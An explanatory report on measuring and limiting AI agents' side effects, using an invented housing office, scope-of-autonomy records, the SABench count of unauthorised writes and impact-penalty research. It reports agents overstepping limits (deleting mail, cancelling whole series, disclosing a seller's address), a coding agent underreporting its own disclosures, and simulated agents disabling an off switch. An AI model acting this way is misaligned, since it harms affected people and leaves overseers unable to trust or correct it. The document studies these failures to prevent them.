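# Setting limits on the reputational, procedural and privacy side effects of AI agents

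## What counts as a side effect when nothing physical is damaged

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in other systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that act on their own towards complex goals under only limited human oversight. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can look up or change a file, send a message or decide an application. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for, or a harm to someone that comes with doing the task. Early research on side effects often used the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. An agent doing office work can cause harm without physical damage, for example by exposing a bank statement or turning a family away without giving a reason.

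The model receives instructions and a goal, plans a step, calls a tool (a function in another program, such as a database search or an email service), reads the result and plans the next step. Some agents also keep a memory of earlier work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes tools that only read data from tools that write, or change, it. An agent with write access can put the model's mistakes into someone's records. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and answers for it. An affected person is anyone the agent's actions affect, whether or not they use it.

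Completing a task does not show that an agent avoided such effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks and compared every change they made with those the user had authorised. The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs also contained an unauthorised write, meaning a change or message outside what the user had allowed. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a single meeting, and the agent cancelled that meeting and then the whole series. Every task contained a deliberate trap, so the 12.8% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The figure also includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and the scoring automatically counts the goal as met. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, it falls to 4.1%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents,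 calls the same pattern "harmful success" and warns that a user who sees the task done may assume the agent behaved correctly and so never look for the damage.

### The housing office

Consider an invented city housing office whose agent handles 2,000 applications for rent support a month. All figures about this office are illustrative.

The agent reads the application form, payslips, bank statements, the tenancy agreement, any medical letters the applicant attaches and the office's notes from earlier cases. It writes to applicants to request documents and announce decisions, to employers to confirm pay, and to landlords to confirm the rent. It also updates the case record. It grants or refuses the support itself in routine cases and passes the rest to a caseworker. The office is the operator. The applicants, their children and their landlords are affected persons, and none of them gives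 the agent instructions.

### Five harms

Privacy loss is the easiest of these side effects to recognise. The Los Angeles Times reported in *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. The agent struck a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, it sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Robb knew about none of this. An agent can also cause privacy loss without disclosing anything. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which classifies 1,901 AI incidents, includes sensitive data that a system infers without consent. That would cover a housing agent that works out an applicant's illness from pharmacy payments in a bank statement, even before it contacts a landlord.

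Discrimination in this setting mostly means what *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, calls allocative harm, in which people lose access to opportunities or essential supports such as housing. IMDA lists grant disbursement as one area where an agent's actions can be unfair to some groups. Suppose 500 of the month's 2,000 applicants speak the city's main language poorly, and the agent refuses 30% of them and 20% of everyone else. It then refuses 150 applicants in the smaller group, 50 more than it would at the 20% rate. The gap does not prove unfair treatment, since the two groups may differ in ways the rules properly count, but 50 more households refused each month is enough that someone should investigate whether the treatment is unfair.

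The way a decision is made can also wrong a person, even when the decision is correct. Procedural unfairness means withholding something the person is owed during the process, such as notice, reasons, a hearing or an appeal. A CalMatters guest commentary, *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026), complains that automated systems often sway rental companies' decisions and leave rejected families with little recourse, though it covers only private rentals and doesn't measure how common the problem is. The housing office could cause the same grievance with a letter that says "application unsuccessful" but doesn't mention that page three of the bank statement was missing.

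A message can damage someone's reputation even if everything in it is true. Suppose the housing agent writes to a landlord to confirm the rent and adds that the office is checking the tenant for undeclared income. The check finds nothing, but the landlord never hears that and declines to renew the lease.

The remaining harm is a shift in institutional responsibility that leaves nobody answerable for a decision. If a family contests its refusal, the office may refer them to the vendor that built the agent, and the vendor may refer them to the company that trained the model. Gardhouse and colleagues treat this fragmented responsibility as a "many hands" problem, and IMDA likewise warns that involving several actors over an agent's life can diffuse accountability. Responsibility can also weaken even when a named employee still signs every decision. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance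 Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), points to automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far. A caseworker who has seen 500 sound recommendations may approve the next one unread.

### How these harms differ from a broken object

The person who sent the robot across the room will probably see the broken vase, but the housing agent's harms fall largely on people who neither wrote its instructions nor see its output. Risk frameworks do not always include a category for such people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts over repeated rounds, one anonymous participant asked for an extra category for people who do not use the AI but bear the consequences of a user's decision.

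Some of these harms also appear only across many decisions, whereas a single inspection shows whether a vase is broken. A reviewer could read all 150 refusals in the language example one at a time, find each defensible, and miss the pattern.

These harms can also surface later than physical damage. A family that the office refuses in January may lose its home in June, and a mistaken note about undeclared income can sit in a file until the next application. The agent's own account may not reveal the harm any sooner. In OhmyNews' *"당신 이메일, 외부에 넘겼다" AI 정보 유출의 피해자가 됐다*, a first-person report in Korean, a journalist describes how a coding agent gave the journalist's email address to an outside service during a literature search. The agent reported a single disclosure, but the journalist counted about 40 in the access logs.

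That journalist found no way to delete the address from the service that had received it. Nobody can undo such a disclosure the way an owner can replace a broken vase. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing the fairness of language models, includes ease of correction among its criteria for how serious a harm is. Many harms in the housing office are only partly correctable. The office can pay the missing support late, but it cannot give back a flat that the landlord has since let to someone else. *HALF* adds that people such as mental health patients and job seekers often lack the resources to challenge a biased decision, so even a correctable harm may stay uncorrected.

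### Where the harm comes from, and what a permission check catches

The usual technical safeguard is a permission check, in which software outside the model compares each action the agent proposes with a list of permitted actions and blocks any that aren't on it. How much this helps depends on where the harm comes from.

A check on which functions an agent can use helps most against an act outside the task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns the suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. A check that withholds the delete function would have prevented the deletions. Without such a check, the agent's ability to delete messages is no evidence that it had permission to do so. In the paper's tests, which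 left the forbidden action technically possible, agents took it in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

The check approves any action within the agent's task, even when the agent carries it out badly. Suppose the housing agent mistakes a monthly payslip for a weekly one, calculates an income more than four times too high, and refuses the application. The check does not block the refusal, because the agent is allowed to refuse applications. A perfect check would not block it either. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, a monitor can keep every protected effect within limits the user has issued. The proof does not establish that an action serves the user's intent, or that information cannot flow from one permitted action into another. Such a flow can expose private information. Suppose the housing agent is allowed to read a medical letter and to write to a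 landlord. A check that looks only at which tools the agent calls will approve both steps, even when the agent includes the diagnosis in the email.

Finally, a permitted act can be harmless alone and harmful in aggregate. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents, each free to place orders of up to $50,000, in a company with a daily limit of $250,000 on total exposure. A single price alert gives all of them good reason to buy at once. Every order was within the individual cap, yet total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. The 2.4 figure can't be applied to a housing office, because it comes from simulated purchases and money adds up more readily than refusals or insults do, but the mechanism does carry over. One request for an extra payslip is a small burden, but if the agent sends such a request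 in 1,200 of 2,000 cases, it creates a queue at the office and families have to wait.

A permission check therefore covers only acts outside the task, and the other two sources need other methods. It also counts breaches, not harm. In the inbox example, the agent's deletions were a breach even though the woman lost no important email. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden act would cause direct harm. Agents overstepped at similar rates, 17.9% when the act would cause harm and 20.8% when it would not. They argue that a harmless breach still matters because it erodes the user's trust and sense of control. Operators should also care because an agent that deletes mail without permission will not always choose promotional mail.

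Real cases can be hard to classify. Muse gave out Robb's address while arranging a pickup, which requires an address. Whether that was an act outside the task or a bad way of doing the task depends on what Robb had allowed, so operators have a reason to write down an agent's permissions beforehand.

### What a current taxonomy lists and omits

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a guardrail, a separate model that reads the record of an agent's run and classifies the agent's behavior as safe or unsafe. Its taxonomy describes each unsafe run by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. The original edition lists ten kinds of harm, including financial, physical and psychological harm. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) adds an eleventh for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that works across many applications. The table compares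 both editions with the five harms.

| Harm | *Agent DoG* | Change in *AgentDoG 1.5* |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss | Privacy and confidentiality harm | None to the definition |
| Discrimination | Fairness, equity and allocative harm | None to the definition |
| Reputational damage | Reputational and interpersonal harm | None to the definition |
| Procedural unfairness | No harm category; "procedural deviation" is a way for the agent to fail | Partly covered by compliance, legal and auditability harm |
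| Shifted responsibility | No category | Partly covered by the same new category |

The entry on procedural deviation covers an agent that skips or reorders steps in a workflow. If the office's workflow never included giving reasons, an agent that gives none has not deviated from it. The new category in *AgentDoG 1.5* comes closer to protecting the applicant, since it covers runs that violate requirements on approvals, data retention, access or audit trails. Those requirements help an investigator reconstruct what happened, and an approval record may well contain a name. But the definition doesn't mention an applicant's right to reasons or an appeal, or require that a person answer for the outcome. The prompt that *AgentDoG 1.5* supplies for judging safety and classifying harm in a single pass also omits the new category, listing only the original ten harms.

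Listing a harm is only part of detecting it. Both editions evaluate one trajectory at a time, so the fairness label fits a run in which the agent openly treats someone worse because of their background. It doesn't cover the 50 additional refusals in the language example, because no single run contains them. *AgentDoG 1.5* also assigns each unsafe run one primary harm. An email that reveals a tenant's debts to a landlord and ruins the tenant's standing with him would count under privacy or reputation but not both, so an operator who tallied the labels would undercount one of them.

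IMDA's framework has a similar gap in its list of five bad outcomes, which are erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption of connected systems. Accountability appears elsewhere, as the organisation's duty to allocate responsibilities clearly. That is a sensible place for it, but an operator who copies only the list of outcomes into a risk register will leave it out. For example, a correct refusal sent to a family without reasons or a named contact does not fit cleanly into any of IMDA's five outcomes or the eleven harms in *AgentDoG 1.5*.

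## Writing down what the agent may change, and counting what falls outside

An operator can settle a question like the one over Robb's address only if it has recorded what it allowed the agent to do. This record, called the scope of autonomy, states what an agent may do, spend and access, and when it must stop and ask. The term comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI added rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025, after releasing an agent that could take actions in the world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the scope of autonomy to the scope of work that a consultant agrees with a client.

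### What a scope contains

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. A sub-goal is a step toward finishing the task, such as confirming an applicant's rent before deciding the application. OpenAI uses "side effect" broadly, to include even the price of a ticket the user asked for. A scope should therefore specify how much time and money the agent may spend, what data and access it may use, and how to choose when these conflict.

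The user and the agent can agree on a scope in conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for flights, a hotel and ground transport for a business trip to London but gives no spending limit. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. Product settings can also set the scope. A user who turns on automatic edits in a coding tool has already agreed that the assistant may change the code.

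OpenAI wants the scope in a semi-structured record, so that software can enforce it and auditors can check it. Its example, ScopeOfAutonomy, has fields for the permitted tools, limits on how the agent uses each tool, the maximum cost, the latest time and additional details in free text.

Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. The housing office handles 2,000 applications a month, or about 95 on each of 21 working days. If the agent starts misreading payslips one morning, a timer that expires every evening gives the office a chance to notice after about 95 applications, whereas with a monthly timer the error could affect 2,000. The timer only helps if whoever confirms the new scope looks at the day's decisions first, and its proper length depends on how much harm the office is willing to let build up.

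The agent must keep to the scope even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, or could do much better with a broader one, it has to ask. Only the original user or developer can approve the change. If a landlord answers the housing agent's rent query by asking whether the tenant has other debts, that doesn't authorise the agent to reply.

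An agent can also pass part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. OpenAI prohibits this unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorise it, and applies the same rule to other high-risk activities such as hacking, deception and acquiring resources. Any sub-agent must work under the same scope as the original agent, including later changes to it, and must follow the same orders to stop. Otherwise a housing agent that may write only to the applicant, the employer and the landlord could get around the limit by having a sub-agent write to someone else.

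### How wide the scope should be

A wide scope leaves more room for surprises. OpenAI therefore recommends giving the agent as little breadth and access as the task needs, which is also the principle of least privilege in software security. But if the scope is so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions repeatedly, they may get into the habit of confirming everything.

If the housing agent needed approval for five actions on each application, it would need 10,000 approvals a month. At one minute each, these would take about 167 hours, roughly a full-time caseworker's working month, and someone approving that many actions is unlikely to notice an email that should not go out. It makes more sense to settle the most consequential questions when drafting the scope and save approvals for cases that need judgement.

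The agent still has duties within its scope. OpenAI wants it to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer actions that it can undo without the user's help. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, the agent may need to back up the data or do a trial run, and it should document what it did and how to reverse or limit the effects. An office can write these precautions into the scope as requirements.

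### A scope for the housing agent

The table shows how the housing office might fill in the record. All entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools (`allowed_tools`) | Read the application file and the office's earlier notes; write to the applicant, employer and landlord; update the case record; record a decision |
| Limits on tools (`tool_constraints`) | Employer: only the one on the latest payslip, and only to confirm pay. Landlord: only to confirm the rent, on a fixed form with no free text. Case record: only the current application, after saving the old version. Decisions: only in routine cases. No deletions |
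| Maximum cost (`max_cost`) | $2 in computing and service fees per application |
| Latest time (`latest_time`) | 6 p.m. on the day a supervisor confirms the scope |
| Additional details (`additional_details`) | Sub-goals: check that the file is complete, confirm pay and rent, decide routine cases. Acceptable side effects: up to two document requests to the applicant and one query each to the employer and landlord. Pause and ask a caseworker if documents conflict, if a file could belong to two people, or if a medical letter affects the decision. No sub-agents |

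The fixed form for landlords prevents one of the harms described earlier because it leaves no space for a remark about undeclared income. "Routine" needs a definition before anyone can enforce it. The office could define a routine case as one with a complete file and an income at least 10% above or below the limit for support.

Software can fairly easily check a cost or a recipient against the record, but it can't reliably tell whether the agent should have noticed that two documents conflict. The office therefore has to test whether the agent notices such conflicts and have caseworkers review a sample of cases.

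The office and its agent also agree on the scope without involving applicants. OpenAI wants agents to choose approaches that cause little disruption to people other than the user, but the office decides how many document requests a family should have to answer. A family that thinks two requests are too many can't change the record.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version makes controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle and gives clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. A user-level principle is a default that developers or users can explicitly set aside. The October 2025 version treated controlling and communicating side effects as a root-level rule, which neither could override.

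Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. He points to a new note against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which supports the earlier rule on sub-agents.

The change gives the housing office a reason to write its own limits rather than rely on the model's defaults, which an instruction elsewhere in the system might override. The office also needs software that enforces those limits. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document.

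### How to count unauthorised writes

Once the scope is in writing, a program can find breaches by subtraction. SABench, the benchmark that *Task Success Is Not Enough* introduces, takes all the writes an agent made and removes those the user had authorised:

unauthorised writes = W − (E ∪ I)

W is the set of writes the agent made, E is the set the user explicitly authorised, and I is a small set of implicitly authorised bookkeeping changes. E ∪ I is therefore the set of all authorised writes. The program describes each write by its tool, its action, its target, the fields it changed and whether it reached anyone outside the workspace.

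Suppose the housing agent has to ask an applicant for a missing payslip. The office has explicitly authorised a letter to her and a change to the "documents requested" field in her record. It has implicitly authorised a new "last modified" date. The agent makes all three changes, but it also emails a former employer whose address appears in an old case note. Subtracting the authorised changes leaves only that email, so the run contains one unauthorised write, which someone outside the office has seen.

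SABench scores agents with a program rather than a language model judge. The program selects the tool calls in the agent's log that succeeded and changed something, then replays them in order on a copy of the starting data to see whether the agent reached the goal. It separately compares each write with the authorised set. Anyone with the same log and task specification can reproduce the result.

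When a request is ambiguous, SABench leaves the explicitly authorised set empty, because the agent should ask before it writes anything. Suppose two applicants named Maria Silva have open files, and a caseworker tells the agent to send Maria Silva her refusal letter. Any letter the agent sends before asking which applicant the caseworker means counts as a breach, even if it goes to the right person.

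The benchmark specifies an authorised set for every task. An office with 2,000 applications a month can't write each set by hand, but software can generate them from the general scope by filling in the applicant, employer and landlord named in each file. The count is then accurate only if the files are. If a file lists the wrong landlord, the software will authorise a message to the wrong person, and the message won't be counted.

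The office should also log the attempts its software blocks. SABench doesn't count failed calls, and if the office did the same, it could record no breaches while its agent tried to email former employers every day.

### What SABench found

SABench's 201 tasks come from 47 templates. Each template combines a kind of trap, such as an ambiguous request or a similar-looking email, with a way of connecting the records. Each model attempted every task once. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports at least one unauthorised write in 15.2% of all 2,211 runs, slightly more than the 12.8% among successful runs. About half of the runs with an unauthorised write had one that was visible outside the workspace.

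Ambiguous requests accounted for much of this. The models wrote something before asking in 38.8% of runs on such requests, even though they were instructed to ask. The 45 ambiguous tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but produced about 57% of the runs with an unauthorised write, as estimated from the published rates.

On the clear requests, 8.4% of all runs contained an unauthorised write, compared with 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal. These rates imply that about 144 runs contained an unauthorised write, and about 60 of those reached the goal. An operator that audited only the runs that reached the goal would therefore have missed more than half of the runs with unauthorised writes.

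Unauthorised writes were also more common when the target was connected to other records. They occurred in 22.1% of runs when the target belonged to a linked structure, such as an email thread or a recurring series, and in 21.0% when related records sat in another tool, compared with 9.4% when the target was largely isolated. The paper presents this as an association, not as proof that the links caused the errors. Still, a housing application is connected to earlier cases, an employer and a landlord, so testing only with isolated files could make the agent look safer than it is.

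The rate of unauthorised writes varied 4.7-fold between models, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Completion rates were a poor guide to this difference. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal in similar shares of runs (87.6% and 88.1%), but made unauthorised writes in 23.9% and 7.5%. Newer models have since appeared, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). An office should therefore test the model it plans to use and not rely on this ranking.

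People do not always agree on which writes a request authorises. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three people from outside the author team judged a sample of writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a decisive majority on 78 writes, agreeing with the program on 72 of them, but other writes remained contested. They also thought that only 10 of 13 supposedly ambiguous tasks needed a clarifying question. A looser policy that counts only externally visible writes lowers the overall breach rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. An office should settle its definition of a breach before it starts counting, or a later fall in breaches may reflect only a changed definition.

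Agents that ask for confirmation commit fewer breaches but also complete less work. In a follow-up on 115 tasks, a confirmation policy cut the rate of unauthorised writes by 52–71% for three models, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Showing a structured preview of each write lowered task completion by less, but it significantly reduced unauthorised writes, in the statistical sense, for only one model. SABench also measures unnecessary questions, because an agent that always asked first could avoid every breach and still be of little use. The housing office should do the same, since a low breach count might mean only that the agent passes every case to a caseworker.

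### Why other tests give different rates

Other tests of agents on ordinary, well-meant requests give quite different figures. *VeriHarm-Bench* reports that coding agents had task accuracy above 95% but completed the task without causing harm only 37.0% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs.

The tests behind these figures measure different things, so the figures do not show that coding agents are several times more dangerous than office agents. SABench counts any unauthorised write, even a harmless one, whereas *VeriHarm-Bench* tests for harm. The percentages also have different meanings. The 37.0% is a share of good outcomes, the 19.2% is a share of all runs with a forbidden action, and SABench's 12.8% is a share of successful runs only.

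The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If half of SABench's tasks had been ambiguous instead of 22%, its overall rate would have been about 23.6% instead of 15.2%, even with no change in the models' error rates on each type of task. The housing office can learn more by running two models on the same set of its own cases, or by repeating that test after each change to the agent.

### What the count leaves out

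SABench counts breaches without weighting them by harm, so an unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a medical letter sent to the wrong landlord. If the housing office recorded 20 such comments one month and one such letter the next, the count would show an improvement.

The count also misses harm an agent does without changing any record. OpenAI's list of side effects includes web requests that contain sensitive data. In one example, a web page invites the assistant to put a user's social security number into a web address to check whether she qualifies for a tax credit. Following that link could expose the number, and only a test for inappropriate disclosure would catch it.

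Even a permitted write can cause harm through its content, as in the earlier example of a diagnosis in an email to a landlord. SABench's method would miss this too, because it records which fields a write changed but not what the agent put in them.

The same applies to decisions. The 150 refusals in the language example could all be routine cases within the agent's scope, so the count of unauthorised writes could be zero even if an investigation later found discrimination.

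## Comparing an action with doing nothing

To measure the harm done by a decision the agent was allowed to make, such as a refusal, the office has to compare the applicant's actual outcome with a baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened. The baseline can be that the agent does nothing or that it leaves the case to a caseworker. The side effect is the difference between the actual outcome and the baseline, excluding the change the task called for.

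Suppose a landlord ends a tenancy a week after the housing agent asks him to confirm the rent. If he had already decided to sell the flat, the tenancy would have ended without the query. If the query made him suspect that the tenant was short of money, the lost tenancy is a side effect. Comparing the tenant's situation before and after the query would not distinguish the two cases.

### Two early penalties

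Researchers first studied such comparisons in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − weight × deviation from the baseline

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argue for penalizing irreversible actions rather than banning them. A modest penalty is enough to make an agent crossing a room go around a vase, because the detour takes only a few extra steps. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban would forbid this, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh a penalty.

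Their measure, relative reachability, penalises an agent for losing access to states it could have reached under the baseline. A state is one possible arrangement of the agent's surroundings. The reachability R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 if it can never get there to 1 if it is already there.

deviation = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

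The "max(0, …)" means only losses count. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases. In the housing office, the simpler measure would treat an email containing one payslip the same as one containing an applicant's whole file, because the agent cannot take back either email.

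*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019; conference version 2020) uses goals instead of states. In its method, attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent a set of goals besides its task. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ, the most reward it could still collect for that goal after a given action.

penalty = sum over all goals of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

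adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The designer sets λ (lambda), the weight of the penalty. The penalty is also divided by a scale, typically the total reward the agent could collect for all the extra goals if it did nothing, so that the result doesn't depend on the units of reward. The extra goals don't have to describe what the designer cares about, because an action such as wrecking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve. In tests on small simulated grids, Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random and found that five were enough.

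The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty, comparing the agent's situation with one in which it had never acted. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all differences left it on.

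### Three baselines and how they fail

Both methods need a baseline, and the researchers compared three.

| Baseline | The agent's situation is compared with | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | The agent blocks changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own finished work |
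| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first failure in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible. With the starting-state baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, although doing so had nothing to do with their task. A housing agent with this baseline would have a reason to keep an applicant's file unchanged even after she reported a new job.

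In a second simulation, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting. In the housing office, an offsetting agent would grant a family support and later withdraw it, because the family would have received nothing without the agent. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it. For example, the family might have signed a lease that depends on the support.

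Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to offset by penalising each action once, when the agent takes it. To catch delayed harm, the method simulates what would follow if the agent then did nothing more. But some offsetting is useful. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so closing the door would not reduce the penalty. The paper therefore returns to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start.

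The same thing could happen with a document request. Suppose the office's software closes an application 14 days after such a request unless someone records the reply. Under stepwise inaction, the agent incurs a penalty for the expected closure when it sends the request. After that, the application will close if the agent does nothing, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to record the applicant's payslip when it arrives.

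Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish useful from harmful offsetting by what the agent undoes. It should undo changes that were only a means to the task, such as opening a door, but keep the task's results. In the housing office, it should delete a temporary copy of a bank statement but not reverse a grant. They found that existing baselines either allowed both kinds of offsetting or prevented both. A designer could reward the agent for as long as the task stays completed, but Lindner and colleagues object that this might lead the agent to ignore later harm or resist being switched off.

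As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest measuring inaction from the start of a limited period. For the housing office, a single application is a natural period. The office could compare everything the agent does on an application with what would have happened if a caseworker had handled it from the beginning. The agent would then have a reason to clean up after itself within a case but not to reopen old ones. The comparison would still miss harm that appears after the case closes.

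### Replacing goals with scorers

An office can't apply the early formulas directly. Exact relative reachability, for example, requires computing how easily the agent can get from every state to every other. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical outside simple grids, and nobody can list every possible state of a family's housing and finances.

The weight λ is also hard to set, because the agent does harm if it is too low and nothing useful if it is too high. Lindner and colleagues note that the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

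Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address both problems. They replace the estimates of future reward with scorers. A scorer can be anything that gives a proposed action a number, such as a small language model or a simple rule. The agent proposes several actions, one of which is the baseline, and gives each a utility, meaning a rating of how well it serves the task. The scorers then rate the same actions:

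penalty = sum over all scorers of |score of action − score of baseline|

The system chooses the action with the highest value of utility − λ × penalty, and the baseline wins ties. After the action, the system receives a loss between 0 for no harm and 1 for full harm, and adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The target is the average loss the operator will accept, and η (eta) sets how fast λ moves. With a target of 5% and an η of 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action.

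### A choice between three actions

Suppose an applicant's payslips are inconsistent and the housing agent needs to establish her salary. This example assumes the office has not adopted the scope rule described earlier, which would already stop the agent from sending her employer anything beyond a salary query. Three scorers rate each action from 0 to 10 for privacy, fairness and reputation, with higher scores meaning less harm. All figures are illustrative.

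| Action | Utility | Privacy | Fairness | Reputation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a caseworker (baseline) | 2 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Send the employer the whole file | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 |
| Ask the employer only to confirm the salary | 5 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |

Sending the whole file is worth 6 − 8λ, the narrow request 5 − λ and the baseline 2. The first two are equal when λ is 1/7, or about 0.14. The agent sends the whole file when λ is below 1/7, asks only about the salary when λ is between 1/7 and 3, and asks a caseworker when λ is above 3.

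Suppose every case offers these three actions, λ starts at 0, and only sending the whole file counts as a loss. With a target of 5% and an η of 0.1, the agent sends two whole files, which raises λ to 0.19. It then makes narrow requests for ten cases, until λ has fallen to 0.14, just below 1/7, and sends another whole file. From then on it sends one in every 20 cases, or about 100 a month.

The method has met its target exactly, but it has not permanently changed how the agent handles whole files. Whenever harm stays below the target, λ falls until the agent does harm again. If the office considers a disclosure unacceptable however rarely it happens, it needs a hard limit with no allowance, such as the scope's restriction on messages to employers. The penalty is better suited to harms the office will tolerate occasionally, such as an unnecessary document request. It controls only the rate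 of harm, whereas a cumulative budget limits the total.

The result also depends on the scorers. If the office added a second privacy scorer that always gave the same score as the first, privacy would count twice, and the agent would switch from the narrow request to a caseworker at a λ of 1.5 instead of 3. A scorer also has to rate how bad an effect is, not just how large. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of the plant's waste. The controller might choose a process that releases a small amount of poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Similarly, a privacy scorer that counted pages would penalize disclosing a one-page diagnosis less than disclosing ten pages of blank forms.

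If the scorers give a harmful action the same ratings as the baseline, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will block the action. For example, a privacy scorer that checked only an email's recipient could miss a diagnosis in the text.

### The test on text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. At each step the player chooses from about five actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, played the game and rated how useful each action was. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust.

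These games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent incurred no loss when every option was equally bad. The table gives the averages for *Hero of Kendrickstone*, which the agent played ten times for 100 steps with each setting.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
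| Always take the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets, and the agent lost no reward with the loosest target. The 5% target was the hardest to meet, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short run of 100 steps. In a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, the violation rates were 6.1%, 8.2% and 12.0%, compared with 30.0% without a penalty. But the agent lost more reward in this game, earning 343 points even with the 15% target, compared with 435 without a penalty.

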